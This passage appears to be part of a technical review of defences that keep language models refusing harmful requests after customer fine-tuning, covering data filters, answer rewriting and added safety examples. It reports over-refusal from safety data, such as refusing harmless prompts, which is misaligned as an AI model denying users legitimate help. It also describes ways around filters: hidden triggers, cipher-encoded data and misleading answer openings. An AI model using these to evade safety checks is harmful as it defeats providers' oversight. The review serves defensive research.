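Here sim is cosine similarity, r_unsafe is the average state for 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and r_safe is the average for the same requests with refusals. The score doesn't require gradients. Filtering Alpaca took half an hour on one GPU, while computing the gradients for He and colleagues' method took three hours on four GPUs.

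Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 Alpaca examples at a time and tested it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate was 3.5% before training, 18.5% after training on random examples, 39.0% after the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and 0% after the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. The 1,000 examples that gradient matching ranked as most dangerous produced a rate of 12.5%, lower than random examples did, so the method worked less well on this model than on the older Llama-2. Li and colleagues also point out that a score based on the first ten tokens would miss an answer that turns harmful later.

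The 0% may overstate how safe the lowest-scoring examples are. Their answers averaged 48 tokens, compared with 138 for Alpaca as a whole and 349 for the highest-scoring examples. A model trained on very short answers may comply with a harmful request in so few words that the judge finds nothing dangerous. Short answers also give the model less text to learn from, so it may have changed less.

### Removing the riskiest fifth

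A provider would normally remove the highest-scoring examples and train on the rest, rather than train on only the lowest-scoring ones. Li and colleagues tested this with 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and maths. The table compares the ASR after removing 2,000 examples at random (left) with the ASR after removing the 2,000 that LARF scored highest (right). The harmful requests came from DirectHarm4, a set of requests chosen because fine-tuned models often comply with them.

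| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (Magicoder) | 28.00% → 22.00% | 14.50% → 10.25% | 37.50% → 31.50% |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | 29.25% → 28.75% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 25.75% → 20.50% |
| Maths (MetaMath) | 18.75% → 18.00% | 14.50% → 14.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

LARF lowered the ASR by more than four points in four of the nine cases and by less than one point in the other five. On a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, filtering the medical data lowered the ASR only from 56.50% to 55.75%. The filter did little harm to performance on the customer's task but didn't give much protection, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that filtering alone can't fully prevent the damage.

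The result may be partly due to how alike most examples in these datasets are, since removing the riskiest fifth leaves thousands that are nearly as risky. Only about 7 in 1,000 of the maths answers were in list form, and even among the 1,000 that LARF scored highest for Llama-3-8B, only 28 were.

### Scores that carry over to other models

A provider that offers several models would have to repeat this work for each one. In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose scores that the provider can compute once and reuse. They take three source models from different developers (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and use nearly the same scaling test as LARF to find the three layers of each that most affect refusals. For each example, they join the states at those layers end to end into one vector h.

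LARF boils all the safe answers down to one average direction and all the unsafe answers down to another. DataShield keeps the 16 most important directions for each kind of answer, on the grounds that one average can't capture everything related to safety. It then measures how much of h lies within those directions:

$$\phi(h,U)=\frac{\lVert UU^{\top}h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

The columns of U are the 16 directions. For instance, if h is (3, 4) and U contains only the first axis, then φ is 9/25. An example's risk is φ for the unsafe directions minus φ for the safe ones, averaged over the three source models.

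Wu and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of Alpaca or Dolly and used the rest to fine-tune four models that had not been used for scoring: Phi-3-medium, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-3-12B. Across both datasets and two sets of harmful requests, the average attack success rate was 48.0% without filtering, 42.4% with random removal and 15.1% with DataShield. The next-best filter, SOT, which learns a weight for each example, reached 23.7%, and LARF reached 24.9%. Filtering barely affected the models' general ability to follow instructions.

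In a second test, on Dolly, the other filters computed their scores with the model that Wu and colleagues were about to fine-tune. DataShield still did better, by a wide margin on Gemma-3-12B (an ASR of 11.6% on HarmBench, against 20.4% for SOT) but only slightly on Phi-3-medium (25.2% against 25.7%). It also needed less compute, taking 64 minutes to score about 14,000 Dolly examples, because it never had to run the 27-billion-parameter target model.

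LARF looks much more useful in these experiments than in its creators' own removal tests. The most plausible reason is that Alpaca and Dolly contain many kinds of task, so a filter can remove the risky kinds and keep the others. A customer with a narrow dataset would probably see gains closer to the small ones on medical and maths data. Even on varied data the protection was incomplete, as Phi-3-medium still complied with 23.5% of the HarmBench requests after training on the filtered Alpaca.

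### GradShield's score

GradShield, the filter that Hu and colleagues propose, begins with a definition of what a filter would ideally measure. An example is harmful to the extent that the finished model would be safer without it. They write this as a leave-one-out score:

$$\text{FIHS}^{*}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Safety}(\theta^{*}_{\setminus x})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Safety}(\theta^{*})\right]$$

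FIHS stands for Finetuning Implicit Harmfulness Score. θ* is the model's weights after training on the whole dataset, and θ*∖x is its weights after training on everything except example x. Safety is the model's average score on a set of harmful requests, and 𝔼 is an average over random factors such as the order of the training examples. If the model scores 0.9 when trained without x and 0.8 when trained with it, the FIHS* of x is 0.1.

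Computing this directly is impractical, since a dataset of 1,100 examples would need at least 1,101 training runs. The definition can also miss harmful examples that resemble each other. If a dataset contains 100 similar harmful examples and 99 are enough to break the model's refusals, leaving out any one of them changes nothing, so each looks harmless.

Both problems disappear if the filter estimates the effect of a single step from the original model, whose refusals are still intact. A step of size η on example x moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the example's loss after any processing by the training algorithm. If S is a safety score with gradient ∇S, the step changes S by about −η g·∇S. Hu and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the leave-one-out score is approximately η times the average of g·∇S over the course of training. The error grows with the number of steps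 and with the square of the step size. Their practical score replaces the average with one calculation at the original weights θ₀, using one harmful request x_s:

$$\text{FIHS}(x)=g\left(\nabla L(\theta_0,x)\right)\cdot\nabla S(\theta_0,x_s)$$

An invented model with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 2) and the step size is 0.1. One example has the gradient (0.4, 0.6) and another has (0.5, −0.3):

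$$(0.4,\,0.6)\cdot(1,\,2)=1.6,\qquad \Delta S=-0.1\times 1.6=-0.16$$

$$(0.5,\,-0.3)\cdot(1,\,2)=-0.1,\qquad \Delta S=-0.1\times(-0.1)=+0.01$$

Training on the first example lowers the safety score by 0.16, so the filter should remove it. Training on the second raises the score by 0.01, so the filter can keep it. The calculation depends only on how each example would move the weights, not on whether its text looks harmful.

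The safety score S has to change smoothly with the weights, which rules out the ASR, because an answer either counts as a success or doesn't. GradShield instead uses the first token of the model's reply to a harmful request:

$$S=\text{logit}(\text{"I"})-\text{logit}(\text{"Sure"})$$

A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The formula simplifies Guo and colleagues' refusal-compliance margin by using "I" (as in "I cannot help with that") as the only refusal token and "Sure" as the only compliance token. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that included harmful examples, "I" began as the most likely first token for nearly all harmful test requests, and "Sure" replaced it within about 25 steps.

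Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could fool this score by starting every harmful answer with "I can help with this". GradShield still reduced the ASR from 100% to 7%. They did not test harmful answers that open with a full refusal and then comply, which would be a harder case for a score based on the first token.

GradShield's score is nearly the same as He and colleagues' two-sided gradient-matching score, with each reference answer cut down to a single token. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, so ∇S is the gradient of the loss on the answer "Sure" minus the gradient of the loss on the answer "I". The main differences are that He and colleagues scaled their gradients to equal length and averaged over ten harmful requests. Using one request seems to lose little, because scores from single requests had a correlation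 of 0.92 with the average over nine others. Because the two methods are so similar, gradient matching's poor results on Llama-3.1 are a reason for caution about GradShield on benign data.

### Choosing the threshold

Score distributions differ between datasets, so GradShield sets its threshold separately for each job. The provider first trains on all the data and runs its safety test. If the model passes, the provider gives it to the customer without filtering the data. If the model fails, the provider scores every example and fits the scores in two ways, with a single bell curve and with two overlapping ones.

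If two curves fit the scores much better than one, the dataset probably contains a harmless group and a harmful group, and the provider sets the threshold at the top of the lower-scoring group. Otherwise, the provider sets it two standard deviations above the mean, which removes about 2% of the examples when the scores follow a bell curve. The provider then retrains on the remaining examples and tests the model again, lowering the threshold if the model is still unsafe and raising it if the model is safe but does the customer's task badly. After a set number of rounds without success, the provider rejects the job.

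Scoring the dataset takes about as long as one training epoch, because each example needs one gradient. Hu and colleagues put the extra computation at 25% for a four-epoch job, but that figure covers only the scoring. The procedure also trains the model both before and after filtering, so a four-epoch job that needs one round of filtering takes about nine epochs of computation. If a customer's data pass the first test, the only extra computation is the test itself.

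### How well GradShield works

The main experiments used the same mixes of dialogue summaries and harmful examples as the tests of content filters. On the openly harmful LATharm data, GradShield reduced the ASR from 98% to 1%. On identity-shifting data, it reduced the ASR from 75% to 1% on average over five runs, while the better content filter left it at 29%. The Anthropic red-teaming data did less damage to begin with, and GradShield reduced the ASR from 16% to 6%. GradShield did not lower the quality of the summaries.

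When Hu and colleagues also combined LATharm with four other tasks, including news classification and maths problems, the ASR after filtering was between 0% and 5%. With the dialogue summaries, the filter worked equally well on three other models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

In another test, they kept the dataset at 1,000 examples and varied how many came from LATharm:

| Harmful share of data | ASR without filter | After one round | After two rounds |
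|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | – |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | – |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

One round was enough when up to 30% of the data were harmful, and two rounds were enough at up to 70%. At 90%, the first round had almost no effect and the second still left an ASR of 25%. The paper's abstract gives the ASR as consistently "below 6%", which is true of most of the experiments but not this one. The exception matters little, because a provider could use other means to recognise and reject a dataset that is 90% openly harmful.

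A more serious limit is that GradShield assumes the safety test is reliable. Hu and colleagues exclude data with hidden triggers and encoded data. A customer could use a hidden trigger to train a model to answer harmful requests only when they contain a secret phrase, or use encoded data to teach it a cipher that makes both the harmful requests and the answers unreadable. In either case, the model could refuse every ordinary test request and pass the first check, so GradShield would not score any examples.

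The scores also work only when they are computed with a model whose refusals are intact. When the researchers used a model that had already been trained on harmful data, the filter no longer separated harmful examples from harmless ones, and the final models became highly harmful. If a customer fine-tunes in several stages, the provider should therefore score each new dataset with the original aligned model, not the customer's latest version.

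### Whether the choice of benign examples matters

GradShield's experiments all include examples designed to be harmful or to make the model obedient. A customer with purely benign data needs to know whether the damage comes from a few bad examples, which a filter could remove, or from fine-tuning in general. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with sets of 100 Alpaca examples. They ranked examples by how strongly their gradients conflict with safety, using one method that follows He and colleagues and another from Guan and colleagues (2025).

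| Starting model | Random examples | Lowest conflict, first ranking | Lowest conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The researchers write that random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples all broke the model's refusals to a comparable degree, but they give figures only for the random and low-conflict sets. Those figures don't quite support the word "comparable", because under the first ranking, choosing low-conflict examples lowered the ASR by 9 to 29 points. The ASR never fell below 52%, though, so the figures do support their weaker conclusion that avoiding conflict reduces the damage without preventing it.

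This seems to contradict He and colleagues, whose lowest-ranked 100 Alpaca examples gave an ASR of only 3.8%. The extra safety training that Guo's team gave two of their models can't explain the difference, since the released model shows the same pattern. Training settings don't explain it either, because both teams updated all the weights for five epochs with the same learning rate and batch size.

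The most likely explanation is that the two teams ranked the examples differently. Guo and colleagues describe comparing each example only with harmful answers, and do not mention safe ones. He and colleagues had already found that this method works badly. The 100 examples it ranked as safest scored 53.1%, almost the same as Guo's team's result, and the figure fell to 3.8% only when He's team added safe answers to the comparison. If Guo's team did use only harmful answers, their experiment is further evidence that this method works badly, and comparing examples with both kinds of answer remains untested on their models.

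That would still not explain the random examples, which gave an ASR of 76.2% in Guo's experiment but 13.0% on Llama-2-7B and 25.9% on Llama-3-8B in He's. The newer model may be more fragile. The tests also differed. Guo's team used HEx-PHI with a judge that labelled answers safe or unsafe, while He's team used AdvBench and counted only the worst score. Running the two-sided ranking on Guo's models, with one judge and one test set, would show how much each difference matters.

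The training method may matter more than the choice of examples. Guo's subset test used full fine-tuning. With LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, the released model's attack success rate had fallen from 6.2% to 2.4%, so a filter would have had no weakening of refusals to prevent. LoRA training on 5,000 examples did weaken refusals, but the subset test did not cover runs of that size, so it can't show whether a few examples caused the weakening.

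### What filtering can do for benign data

Removing the riskiest fifth of the examples can prevent much of the damage on a varied dataset such as Alpaca or Dolly, but it often prevents very little on the narrow datasets that many customers bring. GradShield includes no test on purely benign data that weakened refusals. If the scores of such a dataset followed a single bell curve, GradShield's first round of filtering would remove only about 2% of the examples, which would not help much if most of the examples contributed to the damage.

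Filtering can also remove what the customer wants the model to learn. When He et al. tested this on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B solved 18.4% of the test problems before fine-tuning, 21.0% after training on 100 random problems and 19.2% after training on the 100 lowest-risk ones. Using the lowest-risk problems instead of random ones halved the attack success rate, from 41.0% to 19.4%, but may also have prevented most of the improvement in maths. The test had only 500 questions, so the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

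The trade-off is clearest for lists. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF scored highest for Llama-3.1-8B, 872 had point-by-point answers, compared with 276 per 1,000 across the whole dataset. A company training a model to write repair instructions needs such examples, so filtering them out would defeat the purpose of the training. Turning ordinary answers into lists was enough to raise the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%, so changing how the answers are written might protect refusals without discarding the examples.

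## Rewriting the training answers

A provider can keep every question, rather than removing risky examples, and replace the answers with versions closer to what the aligned model would write. The customer's examples still teach the task, but training on answers the model is already likely to produce should change its weights less, so its refusals should survive better.

### Why familiar wording changes the model less

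Suppose a hardware shop wants a model to answer its customers' questions. One of its training examples asks how to fix a dripping tap, and the answer is "Water off. Swap the washer. Done." Given the question and this answer, the aligned model might rewrite the answer as "To fix a dripping tap, first turn off the water supply. Then take the tap apart and replace the worn washer." This version gives the same advice in the model's own style. If the model assigns a typical token a probability of 0.2 in the shop's answer and 0.7 in its own version, the loss per token falls from 1.61 to 0.36.

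In the extreme case, the model answers the question with no original to guide it. Training on such answers has no effect on average, at least for the first step:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a\mid u)\right]=\sum_a p_\theta(a\mid u)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(a\mid u)}{p_\theta(a\mid u)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_a p_\theta(a\mid u)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The sum runs over every possible answer to the question u, so the probabilities always add up to 1. For example, if a model opens with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Well" 20%, each "Sure" in the data pushes the score of "Sure" up by 0.2 and each "Well" pushes it down by 0.8, so the pushes cancel over many samples.

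The cancellation is exact only for answers sampled fresh from the current model. If training repeats one fixed set of answers several times, the model starts to memorise them and its weights drift. A rewritten answer also isn't purely the model's own sample, because the original answer steers it. Without that steering, the customer's examples would teach the model nothing. Rewriting can therefore reduce the change to the model but not eliminate it.

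### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, turned this idea into a method called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). First, the aligned model receives each instruction together with the original answer, and a prompt tells it to use that answer as a guide and write its own:

$$\tilde a_i\sim p\left(\,\cdot\mid [s_i,u_i,a_i];\ \theta\right)$$

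A simple check then catches bad rewrites. For maths problems, the check extracts the final answer from the rewrite and compares it with the original's. If the two differ, the original goes back into the dataset:

$$a'_i=\begin{cases}\tilde a_i & \text{if the final answers match}\\ a_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Finally, the provider runs ordinary instruction fine-tuning on the questions and the new answers a′. The prompt no longer includes the original answer, so the model learns to produce the rewritten answer from the question alone.

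The check would be a weakness if a customer uploaded harmful data. An aligned model would probably refuse to rewrite bomb-making instructions. The refusal would fail the comparison, and the harmful original would go back into the dataset. Yang and colleagues tested only benign datasets, so a provider would still need a filter for harmful ones.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA and tested it on harmful requests from AdvBench, with and without a jailbreak suffix. The table shows the share of safe answers after ordinary fine-tuning (left) and SDFT (right).

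| Training data | Plain requests | With jailbreak suffix |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.81% | 88.85% |
| Function calls (OpenFunctions) | 98.27% → 99.23% | 87.31% → 94.42% |
| Code (MagiCoder) | 96.73% → 97.88% | 83.65% → 88.65% |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 82.12% → 87.12% | 54.81% → 65.58% |
| Alpaca | 86.54% → 96.15% | 52.69% → 86.15% |
| Dolly | 81.73% → 96.35% | 26.54% → 72.69% |

On Alpaca and Dolly, rewriting prevented most of the damage. It helped much less on GSM8K, where the model still gave unsafe answers to about 13% of plain requests. One reason may be that a worked solution leaves little to rewrite. In the GSM8K example that Yang and colleagues print, the new answer repeats the original's three calculations in nearly the same words.

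Safety improved as they rewrote a larger share of the answers, which supports their explanation that the gap between the data and the model's own writing causes the damage. The main weakness of the evidence is that they counted answers as safe by searching for set phrases, which can misclassify an answer that apologises and then helps.

SDFT seemed to do little harm to performance on the customer's task. It scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on function calls (36.6% against 34.8%) and maths (34.4% against 31.9%), and lower on code (18.3% against 18.9%).

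The Alpaca result also complicates He and colleagues' finding about lists. In one printed example, SDFT turned a single sentence naming three kinds of machine learning into a numbered list with explanations. If such rewrites are common, the list format itself can't be very harmful, because the rewritten Alpaca data did far less damage than the original. Perhaps lists weaken refusals mainly when the model would not have written them itself. The new answer also opens with "I can name three types", and many refusals start with "I", so training on it may weaken refusals less. Yang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

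### Whether the content or the act of training does the damage

Fine-tuning might weaken refusals simply because any further training disturbs the weights. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested this with Meta's Llama-3.2-1B in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They took 14,624 questions each from Dolly and Alpaca and trained the model either on the original answers or on answers it had generated itself. They kept everything else the same, including the use of LoRA and five epochs of training. They repeated each run with five random seeds because the seed alone could noticeably change the measured safety. They scored harmfulness as the share of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench that the model fulfilled.

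With both sets of questions, training on the model's own answers led to much lower harmfulness scores than training on the original answers. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer than before training, though by the end it was slightly less safe. Most of the loss of safety therefore comes from the content of the answers rather than from training itself. People wrote Dolly's original answers and an older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, although Fraser and colleagues describe both as human-written. Neither set was written by the model being trained.

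There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The self-generated answers contained nothing from the originals, so the experiment shows how safe training can be when the model has almost nothing to learn. It's also unclear how often the model refused requests before fine-tuning. The paper describes it as instruction-tuned, but links to the version without "Instruct" in its name, which Meta released without instruction tuning.

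A large gap between the model's answer and the training answer is not always harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reworded harmless instructions so that aligned models tended to refuse them, then paired them with their original harmless answers. Training on these pairs made three models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but only if the gap was large and the model could not close it with a narrow, surface-level shortcut. Such examples would be hard to rewrite. If the model refused to rewrite them and no check caught the refusals, the new dataset would teach over-refusal.

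Training a model on its own answers can still damage it if the training runs long enough or the learning rate is high enough. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) had Llama and Qwen models answer questions once, kept the correct answers and trained the models on them for two epochs. The models' average score on other tasks, two of which were safety tests, fell sharply. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of every epoch, most of the loss disappeared. This fits the mathematics above, where the cancellation depends on fresh samples, although keeping only correct answers also breaks the cancellation. Because the average combines safety tests with other tasks, it doesn't show how much of the loss was in refusals.

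### Safe answers from another model

If it matters how far the training answers are from the model's own writing, even very safe answers could do harm when a different model writes them. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three small models safer by training them on a stronger model's answers, a technique called knowledge distillation. They collected the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained the small models on them for two epochs with LoRA. They then tested the small models on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The table shows the share of these test prompts that got an unsafe answer.

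| Model | Before training | All o1-mini answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Two of the models became less safe. The change in Llama was too small to distinguish from chance across several seeds. Zhang and colleagues partly blame long, careful answers that discuss a sensitive subject without quite refusing, which made up about a third of the data. Training on simple refusals alone made Qwen and Llama safer than they had been at the start, but Gemma still got worse.

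This is evidence against training on another model's answers, but not against rewriting. In SDFT, the model puts the answers in its own words, and the questions are the customer's ordinary ones rather than harmful prompts in ten languages. Zhang's team did not have the small models write their own safe answers to the same prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using another model's answers from the effect of the difficult prompts.

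Models can still become less safe when the training questions are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), three small models learned from larger ones on benign instructions, and all three became less safe on most tests. A Gemma model's attack success rate (ASR) on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points.

### Repeated self-distillation

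*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. The researchers trained each model only on its own answers, using 20 harmful prompts that the models at first refused or answered safely. At each step, the current model answered one prompt with a harmless cue attached, such as the word "Excellent". The researchers then trained it to give the same answer without the cue, and the updated model wrote the next answer.

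After six passes through the 20 prompts, or 120 updates, Qwen3-14B complied with 97% of the SORRY-Bench requests, up from 31%. Microsoft's Phi-4-14B went from 26% to 94% in four passes. These figures come from the checkpoint that did worst on a separate set of validation questions, so they show a worst case rather than a typical result. The models' maths and instruction-following scores did not fall, so a provider that tested only those abilities would have missed the change.

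Adding the cue "Excellent" to a prompt left the original models about as safe as before, or safer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens, that training makes the shift permanent, and that the next round adds another. This fits their measurements, in which the trained models differed most from the originals in the first few tokens of an answer. The cue "Do not help with my request", which pushes those tokens towards refusal, did not make the models less safe.

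Rewriting the answers once does not create the feedback loop, and the same paper includes a similar test. When the researchers had the original model answer the 20 prompts once and ran ordinary fine-tuning on those answers, compliance with harmful requests fell slightly. Compliance also did not rise when they kept the repeated training but used the original model to write the answers throughout. The damage therefore depends on the answer-writing model changing during training.

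The effect also depends on the prompts. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause it, even with the loop. The researchers could produce it with harmless prompts only by searching for ones whose updates pushed the model towards compliance. With those prompts, Qwen3-14B reached 83%. A customer is unlikely to upload such a set by accident.

The loop could still arise if a customer fine-tunes the same model every month and the provider has the latest version rewrite each new batch. The rewrite prompt would then serve as the cue. Using the original aligned model for every rewrite avoids the loop.

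Chen's team found that refreshing the answers every epoch protects a model, which seems to contradict this result. The results probably differ because of the cue. Chen's models answered the question without a cue, so each new set of answers matched what the model would already write. In the recursive experiment, every new answer shifted slightly in the same direction.

### What the customer loses

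Rewriting works by making the training answers more like the model's own, which is a problem when the customer wants the model to answer differently. The hardware shop may have chosen "Water off. Swap the washer. Done." because it wants short answers, and the rewritten version teaches the model to keep its old style.

In *LookAhead Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback when they compared SDFT with their own method. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries and on GSM8K, and tested its safety on HEx-PHI. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

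| Training | Summaries: safe answers | Summaries: ROUGE-1 | Maths: safe answers | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.39% | 25.07 | 99.39% | 26.69% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.09% | 52.74 | 96.67% | 42.91% |
| SDFT | 92.73% | 30.89 | 96.06% | 34.32% |

For summaries, SDFT preserved most of the model's refusals but lost about four-fifths of ordinary fine-tuning's improvement in ROUGE-1. ROUGE-1 penalises good summaries that are worded differently from the reference, so much of the loss may be in style. Style doesn't explain the loss in maths, where SDFT lost more than half of the improvement in accuracy. SDFT also didn't make answers to plain harmful requests any safer after training on maths.

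Yang and colleagues found that SDFT gave higher maths accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Liu's team found the opposite. The two teams' SDFT models scored almost the same, 34.4% and 34.3%, but ordinary fine-tuning reached only 31.9% in Yang's experiment and 42.9% in Liu's. SDFT probably showed no loss of accuracy in Yang's experiment because the ordinary fine-tuning there was weak.

Rewriting can also spoil the format or introduce mistakes. In Yang's function-call example, the answer should be a single line of code, but the rewrite adds a paragraph of explanation that could break a program built to receive only the code. In a Python example, the rewrite includes the false statement that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements of a list, when it returns only the second-to-last. Comparing final answers works for maths but can't catch an error like this.

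New knowledge is less of a problem than new style, because the model can copy a fact from the original answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Their method, which like Yang's is called SDFT, has the model write fresh answers throughout training and trains it towards what a copy of the model would write if given the source text. The trained model got 89% of test questions fully right, against 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. On a separate task, training on a fixed set of the copy's answers, which is closer to Yang's method, beat ordinary fine-tuning but did worse than the full version. Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure refusals.

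The newer method needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and depends on how well the model can use the text it is given. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on science questions. It also had difficulty making basic changes to how a model writes, such as getting a model that answers directly to write out its reasoning first.

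## Adding safety examples

Rewriting the answers can remove part of what the customer wanted the model to learn. A provider can instead keep the customer's data unchanged and mix in safety examples, most of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. This trains the model to refuse while it learns the customer's task. A few hundred examples can make a large difference, but their format and quality matter, and too many make the model refuse harmless requests.

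### How many refusals to add

Safety examples add a second sum to the fine-tuning loss (ℓ is the loss on one example z):

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{z\in D_{\text{user}}}\ell(z;\theta+\Delta\theta)\;+\sum_{z\in D_{\text{safe}}}\ell(z;\theta+\Delta\theta)$$

When the training loss covers only customer examples, refusals can become less likely without raising the loss. Safety examples add a term that rises when refusals become less likely, so later updates counteract the change. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 customer examples and 500 safety examples, and each update uses 128 of them. On average, about three of the 128 are safety examples, so nearly every update trains the model partly to refuse.

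In an early test of the method, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples. They made the safety examples by having GPT-3.5 turn questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data into instructions and write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They then used LoRA to train two sizes of Meta's LLaMA and a model called Falcon for four epochs.

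When LLaMA-7B was fine-tuned without safety examples, 44 of the 50 checked answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples and had fallen substantially by 500 to 1,000. Even with 2,000, the model's scores on three standard question-answering tests changed by less than half a point.

All three were base models with no earlier safety training, so the experiment shows how few examples can teach a model to refuse. An aligned model may need fewer to keep refusing.

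Adding safety examples can also make a model overcautious. With 2,000 of them, LLaMA-7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of the 50 XSTest prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones (for example, "Where can I shoot a photo?"). The standard tests didn't detect this because their questions don't look dangerous. If alarming words appear in the training data mainly in requests the model should refuse, it can learn to react to the words themselves.

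Some of the over-refusal may come from mistakes in the safety data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, sorted Bianchi's examples with a classifier and found that some contain refusals of harmless requests. In one, the instruction is to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the response begins "No, robbery is illegal in Kentucky".

Pham and colleagues studied which safety examples are worth adding when only a few are available. They compared four types, defined by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness most, and the researchers' best methods selected only these. One of these methods, a form of what they call behaviour-aware sampling, also sampled evenly across categories of harm.

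They tested the methods by adding safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples and training Llama-2-7B, again a base model, on the combined data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for harmful requests from SALAD-Bench, reworded to get past refusals. Without safety examples, the ASR was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals spread across categories |
|---|---|---|
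| 50 | 50.73% | 46.94% |
| 100 | 38.67% | 31.42% |
| 150 | 27.39% | 20.39% |
| 250 | 14.36% | 11.87% |
| 500 | 8.70% | 7.79% |
| 1,000 | 7.12% | 6.25% |

Careful selection lowered the ASR by seven points with 100 and 150 examples, but by less than one point with 500, which is within the variation between runs. The number of examples mattered more than how they were selected, since 250 random examples gave a lower ASR than 150 selected ones. Selection is still useful when safety examples are scarce, or when a provider wants to add only a few to limit over-refusal, which rose with the number of examples in these experiments.

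The paper's abstract gives a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data. The 0.05% seems to be a mistake, because the matching result used 100 safety examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

### Alternating between safety data and user data

Instead of mixing the two kinds of data, a provider can switch between them. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, train on safety data for a number of steps, then on the customer's data, and repeat the cycle. By default, each cycle has 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps. With so few safety steps, the model can drift a long way during the customer's turn, so Lisa (short for "lazy safety alignment") adds a penalty for moving away from where the previous turn ended:

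$$\tilde w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\ f(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2$$

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\ h(w)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w-\tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here w is the model's weights, f is the loss on the safety data and h is the loss on the customer's data. The first line is the safety turn, which starts from the weights w_t and ends at w̃_{t+1}. The second line is the customer's turn, which starts from w̃_{t+1}. The penalty grows with the square of the distance moved, and a larger ρ increases it.

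Huang and colleagues aligned a base Llama-2-7B with safe examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers labelled for safety. They then fine-tuned the model to judge whether film reviews were positive, using 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 30% were harmful. The harmful score is the share of its answers to malicious instructions that a moderation model flagged. The table shows averages across these percentages of harmful data.

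| Training | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.28% | 95.32% |
| Mixing in safety data | 43.28% | 95.34% |
| Alternating, no penalty | 46.12% | 95.18% |
| Penalty, no safety data | 32.46% | 87.02% |
| Lisa (alternating with penalty) | 39.58% | 94.75% |

Alternating without the penalty did worse than simple mixing, so Lisa's advantage comes largely from the penalty. Using the penalty without safety data gave the lowest harmful score but reduced accuracy by eight points. The safety data seem to let the model change enough to learn the task while losing fewer refusals.

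The starting model was not very safe. When Huang and colleagues trained it only on safety data, its harmful score was still about 34%. Ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews with no harmful examples barely raised the score, to 34.6%, so Lisa had little damage to prevent and didn't help (34.9%). When 10% of the examples were harmful, Lisa reduced the score from 51.6% to 40.2%.

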